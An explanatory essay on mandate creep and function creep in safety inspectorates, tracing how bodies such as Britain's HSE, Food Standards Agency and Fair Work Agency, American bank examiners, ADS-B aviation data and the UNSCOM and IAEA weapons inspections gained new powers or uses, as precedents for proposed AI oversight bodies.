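# Mandate creep in safety inspectorates, and whether AI oversight bodies face it

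## What is mandate creep, and when does an inspector become a police officer?

An inspectorate is a public body whose staff check whether premises, equipment, records or systems are safe or meet a rule. Its mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, treaty or order gives it. Mandate creep occurs when a body's tasks, powers or uses of information gradually grow beyond its founding purpose, without one open decision on the whole change. The term comes from the military phrase "mission creep", which American newspapers began to use in 1993 in articles about the United Nations peacekeeping operation in Somalia.

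The particular worry with inspectorates is that a body founded to prevent accidents will end up policing people, or gathering information for another body that does. People now have the same worry about proposed AI inspectorates, some of which would track the computing power that developers use and some of which would investigate accidents. But some inspectorates lose powers instead of gaining them, and some come to serve the industry they oversee, which is called regulatory capture.

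### The range of powers

The mildest power an inspectorate can have is to advise. Its staff report what they see and hope that somebody acts on it. Next come the rights to enter and inspect, compel information, order a halt, fine, prosecute and, furthest from advice, watch people covertly. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has nearly all of these powers, so it is a good example.

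HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, describes powers in the middle of the range. An inspector may enter any premises if she thinks it necessary for enforcing safety law. She must come at a reasonable time, unless she thinks the situation may be dangerous, and she may bring a police officer if she has good reason to expect serious obstruction. She can take photographs and samples, demand documents, and order people to leave a machine undisturbed. She can also require anyone who might know something relevant to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true.

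Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the statute on which HSE's work is based, inspectors can issue improvement notices, which require an employer to fix a breach by a given date, and prohibition notices, which require the employer to stop a dangerous activity. Employers can appeal against either. An inspector may also seize an object that threatens imminent and serious injury and, if necessary, destroy it.

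Some regulators set fines themselves. Under the British Act, a court sets the penalty after a conviction, but the warrant booklet that inspectors carry authorises them to start criminal proceedings in England and Wales (HSE, 2022).

Some inspectorates can watch people covertly, as the police do. HSE's *Physical evidence* sets out when inspectors may use "directed surveillance", which is covert observation likely to reveal information about someone's private or family life. HSE expects the need to be rare. Its examples are watching a house to find out who the landlord is, and filming the movement of people and vehicles at a ferry terminal. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires formal authorisation each time. Ofsted, which inspects schools and childcare in England, also has a directed surveillance policy. Neither body uses what British law calls intrusive surveillance, which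 covers activity inside homes and private vehicles.

This order runs from mild to police-like, but it corresponds only loosely to how much harm each measure does. A notice that shuts a chemical plant for a month may harm its owner far more than a camera at a ferry terminal harms anyone.

### Where inspection ends and policing begins

Safety inspectors resemble police officers in that they can enter a factory, demand answers and take the owner to court, but the main difference is what their powers are for. As first passed, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* let an inspector use these powers only to carry safety law into effect, and only within the field of the authority that appointed her. HSE reminds its staff that the Act contains no power of search and seizure. An inspector who wants to search a building needs written consent, and must first explain that the occupier may refuse.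 Prosecutors cannot use answers she compels as evidence against the person who gave them, or against that person's spouse or civil partner. HSE's list of inspectors' powers does not include arrest.

That narrow purpose also helps to explain why inspectors can enter premises so easily. The code of practice that governs police searches does not apply to an inspector's entry under the Act. A manager has to answer her questions, whereas a suspect in an English police station may stay silent. People can accept these terms because the inspector wants to know about things like the guard on the cutting machine. If the same entries and compelled answers begin to help detectives solve burglaries, the police get through the inspector what the law refuses to give them directly, and her formal powers need not have changed. How an inspector uses her powers is therefore a better guide to whether she has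 crossed into policing than how many she has.

A second sign is that an inspector's attention shifts from things to people. The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence, management or protection. Monitoring can be directed at a workplace, for instance to check that it is safe, though Lyon notes that writers on workplaces may use the two words interchangeably. An inspector who records the pressure in a boiler is monitoring equipment, but if she starts to record which workers stood next to it on which days, this fits Lyon's definition of surveillance, even when her reasons are good.

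### Four kinds of change

"The inspectorate has grown" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The first is a change in subject matter. After half a century, HSE inspectors have authority over much besides factory safety. Their warrant booklet also covers working hours, employers' insurance, pesticides, some animal pathogens, fire precautions and the safety of electricity supply, among other things. Each addition has its own named law or regulation. Researchers who study institutions call this layering, which means adding a new task to an existing body instead of founding a new one.

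An inspectorate's powers can change while the subject it inspects stays the same. For example, a body that could only recommend repairs may gain the right to close the building. This is usually the easiest change to see, since it tends to need a new law.

Information can also start to serve a new purpose. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz gives the example of a company that installs a system to control who may enter its grounds, then uses it to track attendance or check that workers wear masks, perhaps with the same gates and cameras.

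Finally, information can reach new recipients. This often accompanies a new purpose, but either can occur alone. An inspectorate that starts using firms' own confidential accident reports to punish them has changed the purpose, even without sharing the reports with anyone else. Telling the fire brigade about a blocked exit adds a recipient but serves the same purpose.

British law also treats who may receive information separately from what they may use it for. Since 1974, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act* has allowed a police constable, if authorised by a chief officer, to receive information from the inspectorate. The section of the Act headed *Restrictions on disclosure of information* (2014) lets the police use it only in connection with workplace-safety law or any statute on public health, public safety or the safety of the State. This kind of limit, a rule that information may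 be used only for the purpose for which it was collected, is called purpose limitation.

One kind of change falls outside all four. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a paper on American welfare agencies, argues that function creep captures outward expansion but misses a change of direction within an unchanged purpose. For example, an inspectorate might spend most of its time advising firms in one decade and prosecuting them in the next, under the same law. That can matter a great deal to the firms, but it is a change in how the inspectorate uses its mandate, and calling it "creep" would make the word less precise.

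### Function creep, and why Koops calls it contestable

Function creep is the counterpart of mandate creep in a data system. It happens when information gathered for one purpose comes to serve another. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) observed that nobody had written a paper on what the term meant, although hundreds of publications a year used it to criticise technology and data policy. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

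In this definition, "proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, so the definition needs a baseline. "Transformative" means the system has become a different kind of thing rather than just doing more of the same. "Imperceptibly" means people did not notice the change as it happened, because each step looked like a small extension of the last.

The word "contestable" is unusual here, since one might expect a definition to describe the change and leave the dispute about it to others. Koops gives his reason in his abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*. Systems acquire new functions all the time, and we often call the result innovation. People use "function creep" when a change in kind worries them and nobody has properly acknowledged it as a change in kind that calls for discussion. Someone who uses the term is therefore claiming that a seemingly continuous development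 included a change in kind, and that this change should be debated. On this account, the missing debate is part of the problem, so a government could answer that part of the complaint by holding the debate late, even if it kept the new function.

Kornweitz objects that this makes creep sound like an exception. He argues that algorithmic systems are built for repurposing and that creep is how they normally operate. He adds that calling something a deviation from purpose assumes that someone has the authority to say what the purpose was. Two Dutch writers had made claims similar to his first point a decade earlier. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, called creep an inherent feature of innovation, and de Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?"), thought it almost impossible to prevent.

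If they are right about frequency, that is a reason to keep Koops's condition, because a term that covered every new use of data would distinguish nothing. Who sets the baseline is a harder question, but it is easier to answer for public inspectorates than for most software, because a statute or treaty usually records what the founders wanted. That record helps only if it is specific. Fox (2014), in *Interest Creep*, shows how American courts let loosely stated interests such as "national security" and "child protection" expand to cover several distinct concerns. The British phrase "safety of the State" could expand in the same way without any change to the wording of the Act.

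### Growth that is not creep

Growth that a legislature openly debated and chose is not mandate creep, although it looks like it from the outside. If Parliament considers whether workplace inspectors should also enforce pesticide rules, hears the objections and votes for it, Parliament has deliberately enlarged the inspectorate's mandate, though the decision may still be a bad one.

The other is a body using a power it has always had. The provision that lets HSE pass information to the police dates from 1974, though somebody who discovers it today could mistake it for recent creep. Covert observation is harder to classify. The 2000 Act made authorisation compulsory, but we cannot tell from that whether inspectors had been watching people covertly before then. The Act either limited an old practice or marks the arrival of a new one, depending on whether they had.

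A vote does not always settle whether a change is mandate creep either, because a legislature can pass a broad clause without anyone asking how it affects factory inspectors in particular. HSE's *Information which may be disclosed* cites section 17 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 as one of its legal grounds for disclosure. Parliament passed that section openly, three months after the attacks of September 2001. It widened the disclosure rules in a long list of older statutes at once, so that public bodies could release information for criminal investigations generally.

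### A test for creep

Four questions sort most cases.

1. What was the body's founding purpose?
2. Which of the four things changed: its subject matter, its powers, the purpose for which it uses information, or who receives that information?
3. Who decided on each change?
4. Did a legislature, or whoever else founded the body, ever debate the whole change?

In a hypothetical city, a lift falls and kills two people, and the council sets up a lift inspectorate with power to enter buildings, examine lifts and shut down dangerous ones. To trace bad repairs, the inspectorate makes owners fit card readers to lift machine rooms and send it the entry logs, which record whose card opened which door and when. It deletes the logs after 90 days.

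A detective looking into thefts from a tower asks for one week's log, and the chief inspector, seeing no harm in it, sends the file. More requests follow. A year later the police and the inspectorate sign a short memorandum that gives the police any log they ask for. The police then mention that 90 days is a rather short time to keep logs, and the inspectorate starts keeping them for two years. Next it extends the card readers to the lifts themselves in blocks of flats, citing vandalism, so the log now shows when residents come home.

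The inspectorate was founded to stop lifts from killing people. It still deals with lifts and has gained no new powers over anyone, so a reader of its statute would find nothing wrong. But the purpose of the logs and the list of people who receive them have changed. The chief inspector decided on the first step, officials on both sides decided on the rest, and the council never debated any of it. This is mandate creep, and the log has undergone function creep. The inspectorate now keeps a record of residents' movements for the police, although no lift inspector has arrested anybody.

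The first request alone would not have been mandate creep, because creep is gradual and one file for one case is a single event. If the council had openly debated police access and voted for it, the lift inspectorate would have a second job, which residents might hate but could vote against. If the founding law had allowed police access, the detective would have been using an old power. If the police had wanted the log because a second lift had fallen, the recipient would have been new but the purpose would still have been lift safety. The limits in the British Act of 1974 would probably permit that last request but not the one about thefts. The 2001 Act makes it much less certain that the theft request would be refused.

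Prins raises another risk that applies here, the loss of data quality. The log shows that a card opened a door. That is good enough for finding out which firm serviced a lift, since a wrong name can be corrected with a phone call. It is much weaker evidence of where a particular person was on a particular night, because people lend their cards.

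## Which national safety bodies have gained policing or surveillance powers?

Several safety bodies in Britain and the United States have gained policing or surveillance powers, in different ways. Parliament voted to let British labour inspectors stop and search people. American airports bill pilots using a signal meant to prevent collisions, though nobody voted to allow this. The powers of Britain's Food Standards Agency and American bank examiners were approved less openly than the labour inspectors' powers, but more openly than the airports' billing.

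### From food safety to food crime

Parliament created the Food Standards Agency (FSA) through the Food Standards Act 1999, with the main objective of protecting public health from risks in food and otherwise protecting consumers' interests in relation to food. The consumer objective matters here because a lasagne made with horse instead of beef may be safe to eat but still cheat the buyer.

For some years the FSA could also obtain communications data, which show who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. In 2015 ministers took this power away from 13 bodies. IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016), by the commissioner who then oversaw the power, lists the FSA, the Environment Agency, the Pensions Regulator and Royal Mail among them.

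The bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 then proposed to give the power back to the FSA to prevent and detect crime. The commissioner pointed out that the agency had never reported using it. But the bill left out Royal Mail, which had used the power effectively against fraud and theft until losing it.

The FSA had just acquired a crime unit. This is therefore a more likely reason for it regaining the power than past use, which cannot explain who got the power back. The National Food Crime Unit followed from an official review of the 2013 scandal in which horse meat turned up in products sold as beef. Quinn (2025), who heads the unit, dates it to May 2015 in *National Food Crime Unit boss*. Its objectives included preventing dishonest people from making food unsafe or inauthentic.

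For its first ten years, the unit relied on other bodies for much of its work. Partners had to apply for search warrants, seize evidence and supervise interviews with suspects under arrest, according to Food Safety News' *Food fraud unit secures enhanced powers* (2025). The FSA wanted to lead complex investigations independently, as it explained in its *Summary of FSA consultation responses on enhanced powers for the NFCU*. It also hoped to reduce the burden on the police and local councils.

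Food crime officers gained their investigation powers in stages. The *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* let a minister grant them later, by regulations, choosing from those in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the main statute on police powers in England and Wales. According to a government memorandum published by UK Parliament, the aim was to keep the officers' role "as flexible as possible".

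The FSA consulted on a first set of powers in 2022. In July 2023 it opened a second consultation, the *Consultation on the Additional Proposal for Enhanced Investigatory Powers* (2023), on an additional power to enter and search a suspect's premises without a warrant after an arrest. The Grocer noted that other non-police bodies, such as the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, already had this power. The FSA stressed that it had "no intention" of seeking powers of arrest for its own officers.

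*The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and the Criminal Justice* (2025), published by the legal database BAILII, took effect on 1 May 2025. It allows food crime officers to obtain and carry out search warrants, seize evidence, including computer data, and search premises after an arrest. Officers can also ask arrested suspects to explain a suspicious object or their presence at a particular place, and a court may draw conclusions if they refuse. The health department produced no impact assessment because it foresaw no significant effect on business or the public sector. Companion rules, *The Food Crime Officers (Complaints and Misconduct) Regulations 2025*, extended the complaints system of the Police Reform Act 2002 to the new officers.

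The FSA shows two of the four kinds of change. Its powers have clearly grown, and its subject matter has shifted from unsafe food towards food fraud, though the 1999 Act partly covered fraud from the start. The 2025 regulations do not allow records of ordinary hygiene inspections to be used for new purposes or shared with new recipients.

The expansion of the FSA crime unit's powers was fairly open. Parliament passed the enabling clause, the FSA consulted twice, and ministers laid the regulations before Parliament. The order of events comes closest to mandate creep. The crime unit came first, and the argument for each later power was that the unit could not do its job without it. Anyone who doubted that a food safety agency should run criminal investigations would have had to object in about 2015, before the unit had any search powers. The practical benefit of the new powers is that the unit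 no longer has to wait until a police force has officers to spare.

### Who else can obtain communications data

The Food Standards Agency is one of many safety bodies with access to communications data. Schedule 4 to the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lists them and the purposes for which each may seek the data.

- The FSA and Food Standards Scotland may seek data to prevent or detect crime.
- The Health and Safety Executive, the Environment Agency and the medicines regulator may do so for crime or for public safety.
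- The Maritime and Coastguard Agency may do so for both of these purposes and to prevent death or injury.
- The air, marine and rail accident investigation branches are on the list too. Their principal inspectors can approve requests themselves only in the interests of public safety.

Ministers added the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which tests vehicles and drivers, in 2025.

At least five of the 13 bodies that lost the power in 2015 have since regained it in whole or in part. The FSA regained it with the 2016 Act, and the Environment Agency and the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which guards nuclear sites, did so in September 2020. The Pensions Regulator had it back by 2024, and the environment department regained it in 2025 for a counter-fraud team.

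The counter-fraud team was one of seven additions that a committee of MPs considered in June 2025, along with the Intellectual Property Office and the Security Industry Authority, which licenses security guards. Kit Malthouse, a former Home Office minister who had voted for the 2016 Act, told the committee that the Act's critics had predicted this, warning that "everybody would grab these powers just in case they needed them". He could see why the vehicle agency might want location data, but asked what use such data would be in a patent dispute. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the Intellectual Property Office helped to fight organised counterfeiting and illegal streaming, and added that "we do not do mission creep", according to Hansard's *Draft Investigatory Powers (Communications Data) (Relevant Public Authorities and Designated Senior Officers)* (2025).

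Jarvis's main statistic was that investigators use communications data as evidence in at least 95% of serious organised crime cases. This shows how much detectives need the data, but it shows little about whether vehicle inspectors do. The approval procedure is better evidence for his side. Each new body had to submit a business case to the Home Office, which then consulted the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who now oversees these powers, for 12 weeks. He agreed that all seven had made a clear case.

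The existing entries had received less scrutiny. Ten English ambulance trusts were on the list, and one peer recalled that they had originally been included because of malicious emergency calls. When the Home Office asked whether they still needed the power, six asked to come off, one wanted to stay and three never replied. According to Westminster Brief's *Investigatory Powers (Communications Data) (Relevant Public Authorities and Designated Senior Officers) Regulations* (2025), the Lords minister explained that those three were left on for fear that they might use the power without realising they had lost it. Lord Harper, a former chief whip, objected that trusts that had not replied had hardly shown a compelling need.

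That objection seems partly right, because if bodies keep their powers by default, the list can grow even if nobody wants it to. But it can also shrink. In April 2026 the Home Office issued regulations removing the ambulance services in England and Northern Ireland, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Home Office issued Investigatory Powers (Communications Data) (Relevant Public Authorities) Regulations* (2026). Malthouse had predicted that more bodies would ask to join within 12 months. Ministers did revise the list in spring 2026, but one change removed these services and another moved an existing power to a new agency.

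IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the latest figures. Police and other law enforcement agencies accounted for 332,033 of the 345,567 authorisations for communications data in 2024. "Wider public authorities", the group that includes regulators, accounted for 2,129, or about 0.6%, more than double their 969 in 2020. The group also includes bodies with no safety role, so safety inspectors may not be behind the rise.

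By contrast, the same group's authorisations for directed surveillance fell from 1,122 in 2018 to 423 in 2024. Three of its members may also hack into devices with a warrant, but none did so between 2020 and 2024. The FSA likewise held an intrusive power for years before 2015 without using it.

Safeguards have become stricter as the list has changed. In 2016 an official inside each body approved its requests, but the seven bodies added in 2025 must apply to the commissioner's office. In 2024 that office authorised 291,345 applications, rejected 65 and sent back 29,129, or about one in eleven, for more work, most often because they did not show that the data were necessary. The returns suggest that the office does not approve requests automatically, even though it rejects very few. Malthouse was separately concerned that the commissioner both authorises requests and judges whether the system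 works properly.

The list is a better candidate for mandate creep than the food crime unit. Each addition is lawful and public, but MPs cannot amend the regulations that make it, only approve or reject them. The June 2025 debate covered that year's changes and did not revisit how many regulators should be able to find out whom people telephone.

### From gangmasters' licences to the Fair Work Agency

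In February 2004 at least 21 Chinese cockle pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay, in north-west England, when the tide came in. They were working for a gangmaster, someone who supplies labourers to others. The same year, Parliament passed the Gangmasters (Licensing) Act, which created the Gangmasters Licensing Authority.

The authority had the narrow task of licensing businesses that supplied workers for farming, horticulture, shellfish gathering and related processing and packaging. A gangmaster had to meet standards to get a licence, and operating without one was a crime. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill (Nineteeth sitting) Debate* (2025), a speaker defended the focus on these industries on the grounds that they use seasonal and temporary workers, whom employers can more easily abuse.

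But forced labour also occurs in businesses the licensing scheme did not cover, such as car washes. The Immigration Act 2016 therefore renamed the body the Gangmasters and Labour Abuse Authority, let it investigate labour market offences across the economy, and allowed ministers to give some of its officers police powers. The *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (Application to Labour Abuse Prevention Officers)* (2017) regulations granted these powers from 30 April 2017, including the power to stop and search people and vehicles.

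Within about 13 years of the drownings, both the authority's subject matter and its powers had changed. A licensing inspector checks whether a business meets the conditions of its licence, whereas an officer who searches a van for evidence of forced labour is investigating a crime, and the people in the van may include both the suspect and the victims. The change was useful because the authority could now pursue an abusive employer who had never needed a licence, instead of handing the case to the police.

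The authority is now part of the Fair Work Agency, which the government launched on 7 April 2026 under the *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The agency's chief executive, Pinney, writes in *Working together to make employment rights easier to understand and uphold* that it also includes the inspectorate for employment agencies and the office of the Director of Labour Market Enforcement. It will take on minimum wage enforcement in April 2027. According to the official summary *Fair Work Agency*, the agency can impose civil penalties and will later enforce rights such as holiday pay.

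This is a case of layering. Ministers described the agency's new access to communications data as a transfer from the authority. According to Westminster Brief's *Employment Rights Act 2025 (Investigatory Powers) (Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2026* (2026), officers doing the authority's former work on criminal cases would keep the same tools, under the same thresholds and safeguards.

If the agency keeps to that, the merger gives nobody new access to phone records. The risk is in daily work, because officers with police powers now work alongside colleagues who check ordinary employers' compliance. An official who finds unpaid holiday pay might pass the file to a colleague who can search people. That could expose a trafficker, or it could turn a routine pay inspection into a criminal inquiry. The agency is only six months old, and which happens more often will depend on its rules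 for sharing information.

Critics have attacked the Fair Work Agency as both too powerful and too weak. McDonald (2026), in *Angela Rayner's new workers' rights agency handed powers to arrest*, reported for the broadcaster GB News that the agency could make arrests, use reasonable force and carry out surprise inspections, and that it had been dubbed the "jobs police". But police-style powers for labour inspectors had already existed for nine years. A day after McDonald's report, the University of Glasgow's *New Fair Work Agency risks becoming a 'toothless watchdog', experts warn* (2026) summarised a briefing by the law professor Ruth Dukes and her co-author David Whyte, who feared that the agency would repeat the weak enforcement of the past and fail to protect workers.

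This is the clearest case of open growth under the test for creep. Parliament changed the body's name, tasks and powers in 2016 and voted again in 2025. It decided in public to let labour inspectors search people, though some may think they should not have that power.

### American bank examiners

American bank examiners originally checked whether banks could pay their debts. Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 1863 to charter and supervise national banks, and its examiners looked at loans, reserves and accounts. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, later took on similar work for other banks.

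Bank supervision began to cover customers' conduct with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress was worried about tax evaders and criminals hiding money in foreign accounts, so it required banks to keep records and file reports that would be useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". Treasury rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1976 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* that the Constitution does not protect customers' interest in their bank's records about them. Congress responded two years later with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which restricted federal agencies' access to those records, with exceptions.

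Three further laws widened the task.

1. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made money laundering a federal crime. It also told the banking agencies to require compliance procedures at every bank and to review them during examinations.
2. An Act of 1992 let the Treasury require banks to report suspicious transactions, and forbade a bank to tell the customer that it had done so.
3. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added duties to verify customers' identities, and made intelligence work against terrorism one of the purposes of the reports.

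Examiners usually check whether a bank is looking for money launderers, rather than searching themselves, and the bank faces penalties if its system is poor. The bank monitors its customers, and its reports go to the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, from which police and prosecutors can obtain them. All four kinds of change occurred here. Examiners gained a new subject, their agencies gained new grounds for penalties, criminal investigators began using records that banks had kept for business reasons, and those records reached new recipients.

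The system does catch serious failures. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminals moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Critics usually object to the volume of reports. Banks file over four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because failing to file a necessary report can cost a bank far more than filing an unnecessary one. Most people who are the subject of these reports never learn of them.

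The word "creep" fits these steps poorly, because Congress voted for each of them and the 1970 Act was about criminal investigations from the start. It fits the use of "reputation risk" better. From the 1990s, supervisors told examiners in guidance to consider whether bad publicity might hurt a bank. Bad publicity can affect a bank's soundness, since depositors may flee, but the guidance also gave examiners a reason to question a bank's dealings with lawful but unpopular customers. Suspicion that regulators were doing this grew after 2013, when the Justice Department, in Operation Choke Point, investigated banks that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were closing lawful accounts under pressure from regulators. Defenders replied that the operation had stopped real fraud, and that a bank may drop a risky customer for its own reasons.

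The regulators have since retreated. In March 2025 the OCC said it would stop examining banks for reputation risk, and the Federal Reserve made a similar announcement in June. In August President Trump ordered the banking regulators to remove the concept from their guidance. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a binding rule in October, and the rule-making continued into 2026. Examiners had acquired this task through guidance and lost it through an announcement, so without a binding rule a later agency head could restore it in the same way. The duties Congress had imposed, including reviewing money-laundering controls, remained in place throughout.

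### The aircraft signal that became a billing record

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) is a radio signal that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and speed about once a second. In aviation, "surveillance" means tracking where aircraft are. Air traffic controllers use the signal alongside radar, and pilots with a receiver can see nearby traffic on a screen. In 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring aircraft to carry the equipment in most busy American airspace from January 2020.

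The signal is unencrypted so that other aircraft can read it, which means anyone with a cheap receiver can read it too. Some airports, or companies working for them, began matching the signals to the public register of aircraft owners and billing the owners for landing fees. This lets a small airport with no night staff charge everyone who uses the runway, which spreads the cost of maintaining it. Pilots' groups objected that the government had made owners buy safety equipment that others then used to charge them. They also feared that some pilots would skip practice landings or switch off the signal to avoid a bill.

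ADS-B signals can also help enforce flying rules, because they leave a record of where and how low an aircraft flew. That record may settle a complaint that would otherwise rest on conflicting accounts, but it also lets officials look for violations that nobody has reported. Congress restricted this use in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which bars the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation of a person based solely on ADS-B data. The Act also lets private owners ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from the public, which makes it harder to bill them. The Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act, which Senator Ted Budd and Representative Bob Onder introduced in 2025, would extend the limit on investigations to other officials and prohibit using the data to charge fees.

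Of the four cases, this one most resembles the invented lift inspectorate and its door logs. The FAA did not need new powers, and its subject matter stayed the same, but the information was put to a new purpose by new users. Airports and their contractors each decided to use it for billing, and Congress took up the question only after the billing had begun. This is function creep more than mandate creep, because most of those who found the new use worked outside the FAA. The FAA could not have prevented it by keeping the data to itself, because a signal that only the FAA could read would not warn pilots about one another.

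## What happened when international weapons inspectors took on new tasks?

In the 1990s the United States secretly spied using equipment that United Nations weapons inspectors had installed in Iraq. Outsiders also found a new use for equipment that a safety agency required at American airports, but they did so openly and not for spying.

A national inspectorate answers to one legislature, but an international one answers to its member states, which may also lend it staff, supply it with intelligence, vote on its powers and have to open their own sites to it. Some people now propose an international body to verify how countries use AI computing power. It would probably work under the same conditions, so weapons inspectorates are its nearest precedents.

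When people complain that weapons inspectors have exceeded their mandate, member states may have voted to widen it, a member state may have secretly used the inspectors for its own ends, or a government under inspection may be accusing the inspectors because it wants them gone. All three can happen in one case, and a government's accusation can be true even if it serves that government's interests.

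### UNSCOM and the eavesdroppers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical and biological programmes and the missiles, and made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responsible for the nuclear programme.

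Many Security Council members and inspectors thought UNSCOM's work would take perhaps a year, according to a history by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM. If UNSCOM had succeeded, it would have closed. Instead, its inspections lasted until 1998, under a resolution whose broad terms left much room for interpretation.

UNSCOM depended on governments for nearly everything. They lent it inspectors, many of whom stayed on their home countries' payrolls, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. More than 40 countries were helping by 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Intelligence services also suggested where to look, but UNSCOM decided which sites to inspect. It had little choice but to accept this help, because Iraq was hiding weapons and UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own.

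Iraqi units used radios to coordinate hiding material from UN inspectors. To try to learn what was being moved and where, inspectors carried commercial scanners in 1996 and 1997 and recorded the coded traffic. Couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, *Washington Post*). Because the recordings came from Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, they could be as useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him as to an inspector planning a visit.

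The story came out over three days in January 1999. Gellman (1999) first reported, citing confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, that Annan had seen convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop. Annan's spokesman rejected this account of what Annan believed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, said his team were "absolutely not" spies. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspectors' mission. By the third day, American and UN officials were telling the *Washington Post* that the United States had monitored Iraqi communications on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed.

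UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, code-named Shake the Tree. They apparently did not know about a second one, which Gellman described in March. The American technicians who installed UNSCOM's remote cameras at Iraqi sites hid antennas in the system to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* pointed out that this second operation had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment on it, so the public evidence is weaker than for the first.

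The two operations failed in different ways. Shake the Tree looks like mandate creep. Listening to the men who were hiding weapons was arguably part of UNSCOM's job, but the recordings came to serve another purpose that the Security Council never voted on. The hidden antennas were covert misuse by a member state. UNSCOM's leaders had not expanded its work, and a narrower mandate would not have protected them.

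Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the charge turned out to be partly true, although Iraq also had a motive to make it, since it wanted to keep its secrets and end economic sanctions. In 2002 the American media-criticism group FAIR found that the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe*, the two newspapers that had exposed the spying, were now describing it as only an Iraqi allegation.

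The inspections had already ended when the disclosures came. The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq then refused to let them back. Arms Control Today said the January and February reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, instead blamed shaky political support, and noted that UNSCOM had uncovered much of Iraq's weapons programme. The two explanations are compatible, because the Security Council was already divided over Iraq and the reports gave members who wanted to close UNSCOM a respectable reason to do so. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

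### How UNMOVIC differed

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, unlike UNSCOM's, and a share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for their work, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return. Its chairman had to consult a College of Commissioners and report to the Security Council every three months.

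These rules would have prohibited the first eavesdropping operation, in which foreign analysts received what inspectors had recorded. They might not have stopped the second, because the technicians who hid the antennas were already deceiving UNSCOM. To catch them, UNSCOM would have needed its own engineers to take the cameras apart.

The redesign also had drawbacks. A government that gets nothing in return has less reason to share its best intelligence. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, raised a different concern in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*. He said the resolution that created UNMOVIC allowed inspectors to eliminate weapons as well as monitor Iraq, but was written as though elimination mattered less.

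UNMOVIC inspected for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003, which was too short a time to show whether its rules would have held. It did not get a new task afterwards. When the Security Council wound it up in 2007, The Herald reported that talk of a standing agency to inspect other countries when needed had come to nothing.

### The IAEA and what Iraq did not declare

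Before 1991, the IAEA had missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq for nearly the opposite reason. It had stayed too close to its usual task.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks called safeguards, which work much like an audit. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with the records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. If the amounts match, they can conclude that nobody has diverted the declared material to a bomb.

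Iraq hid a second nuclear programme from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors. They regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment, some of them in other buildings at the same complex. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN Security Council resolution 687 gave it much wider access and governments gave it intelligence.

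The IAEA faced practical obstacles as well as legal ones. It could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it had never done so, and it would have needed to know where to look. In practice it checked what governments showed it. Its inspections in Iraq probably did more harm than having none, because the clean reports reassured other countries.

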